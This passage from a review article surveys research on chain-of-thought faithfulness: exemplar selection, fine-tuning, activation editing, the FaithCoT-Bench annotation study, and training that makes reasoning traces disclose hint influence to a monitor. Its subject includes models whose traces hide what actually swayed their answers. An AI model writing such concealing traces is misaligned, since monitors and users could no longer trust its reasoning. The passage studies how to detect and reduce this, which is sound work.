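| Deterministic faithful | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Stochastic uniform | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Stochastic faithful | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Exemplars raised faithfulness slightly, but those without any reasoning did about as well as those with the most faithful reasoning. Ley and colleagues write that choosing the most faithful exemplars beat choosing at random, with one exception, but their published figures do not support this. For both kinds of trace, the most faithful exemplars scored higher than random ones in three of the nine model-dataset combinations and lower in four. With only correctly answered questions, they scored higher more often, but the average gain was only about 0.01.

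Their significance tests give the same impression. Including the versions with the correctness filter, there were 72 comparisons against the exemplars without reasoning. Five were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and two of them were declines.

The clearest trade-off was for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where the deterministic faithful rule raised faithfulness from 0.04 to 0.09 but lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81. In most other cases, the changes in accuracy were within the margin of error of about five points.

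Fine-tuning had larger but less consistent effects. Training GPT-3.5 on its most faithful traces raised faithfulness on LogiQA from 0.40 to 0.51 but lowered accuracy from 0.47 to 0.43. For Llama 3, the best result on LogiQA (0.65, up from 0.41) came from training on answers without reasoning.

The third method, activation editing, changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Ley and colleagues looked for attention heads (small components of the network) whose activity predicted how faithful a trace would be. They then shifted the signals of the two, four or eight most predictive heads in the "faithful" direction. This produced no significant improvement in Llama 3, and the best settings differed between datasets.

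The measure may partly explain why choosing exemplars did so little. A trace scores high when the model could not guess the answer from the question alone, so the rule partly selects hard questions. The exemplars' traces also could not show the model how to acknowledge a retrieved neighbour's influence, because it wrote them without any neighbours in the prompt. This experiment is the closest test of whether better exemplars can make a frozen model's traces faithful, and the results give little reason to expect that they can.

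### Judging a single trace

Most of these scores describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, but a user often needs to know whether to believe one trace. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,183 traces from four models on logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two annotators labelled each trace faithful or unfaithful, looking for signs such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and arguments that considered only the chosen option.

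They judged 23% of the traces with right answers to be unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), but only after they had discussed disputed cases and discarded those they could not settle.

The annotators' high agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, not that they knew how the models reached their answers. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. In one trace, the model states that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes that it was never an abbreviation. The annotators marked this as unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning, though it is hard to see what it overturned. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether such signs match the models' actual decision processes.

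They then tested how well automatic methods could reproduce the annotators' labels. The F1 scores below are for finding unfaithful traces, averaged over the four models and four subjects.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model judging the whole trace | 62 |
| Language model judging each step | 55 |
| Inserting mistakes | 45 |
| Cutting the trace short | 41 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
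| Random guessing | 32 |

The judge of whole traces had an advantage because its prompt described the same kinds of fault that the annotators looked for. The edits instead test whether the answer depends on the trace. Their low scores show that the two approaches often disagree about individual traces, but not that the edits are worse at finding unfaithful reasoning.

The judge's average F1 for detecting unfaithful traces fell from 74 on Llama 3.1 8B's traces to 47 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful traces. But F1 also tends to fall when fewer traces are unfaithful, and the F1 of random guessing fell from 40 to 23 between these models.

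### Training the model to disclose its influences

Changing the model's weights has worked much better than choosing exemplars. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a model questions with a hint, such as the user's opinion. A second model read the first model's reasoning trace and predicted what it would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace to state how the hint had affected its answer. Hase and Potts then trained the first model to produce traces that led to correct predictions more often and misleading traces less often.

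One of their tests used SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based, with two labels instead of three. Before training, a monitor that read the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b detected 12% of the answers that a hint had changed. After training, the monitor detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The model could still follow the hints, but its traces now usually disclosed this.

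Prompting helped, but less than training. Hase and Potts told Qwen3-235B how they would test its traces, but training beat their best prompt by 25 points on a score that combines detections and false alarms. Size alone did not help, since Qwen3 models with 4 and 235 billion parameters both scored about 35% before training.

The improvement was also limited to certain influences. When hints argued against an answer instead of for one, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. When the researchers replaced the hints with related questions, such as asking for the least instead of the most, training improved prediction accuracy by only about two points. It is therefore unclear whether a model trained on hints would also disclose the influence of its retrieved neighbours. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly rewards explanations that mention a factor if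 and only if it influenced the decision. Developers could apply such a reward to neighbours by swapping them during training.

### Checks for a frozen model

A user can run trace edits without changing any weights, as long as the model can continue from an edited trace. The user deletes any sentence that names the label, changes the sentence that seems decisive, and checks whether the label changes. As in the swap test, some labels will change by chance, so the user also needs continuations from the same point without an edit for comparison.

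With retrieved exemplars, the user can combine the two tests. If two sets of neighbours produce different traces and different labels for the same text, the user can swap the traces between the two sets. If the labels swap too, this suggests that the neighbours affect the label mainly through the trace. If each set of neighbours still produces its original label, this suggests that they affect it without going through the trace. None of the studies above combined the tests in this way.

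These checks can show that the model used a particular sentence, but not that the trace includes everything that influenced the label, since the retrieved neighbours may have shaped the sentence itself. The checks also take several runs per text, so a bank would probably test a sample, which gives a rate for the whole system rather than a verdict on each message. A reviewer deciding whether one person's post is criminal would still have to judge the post itself.
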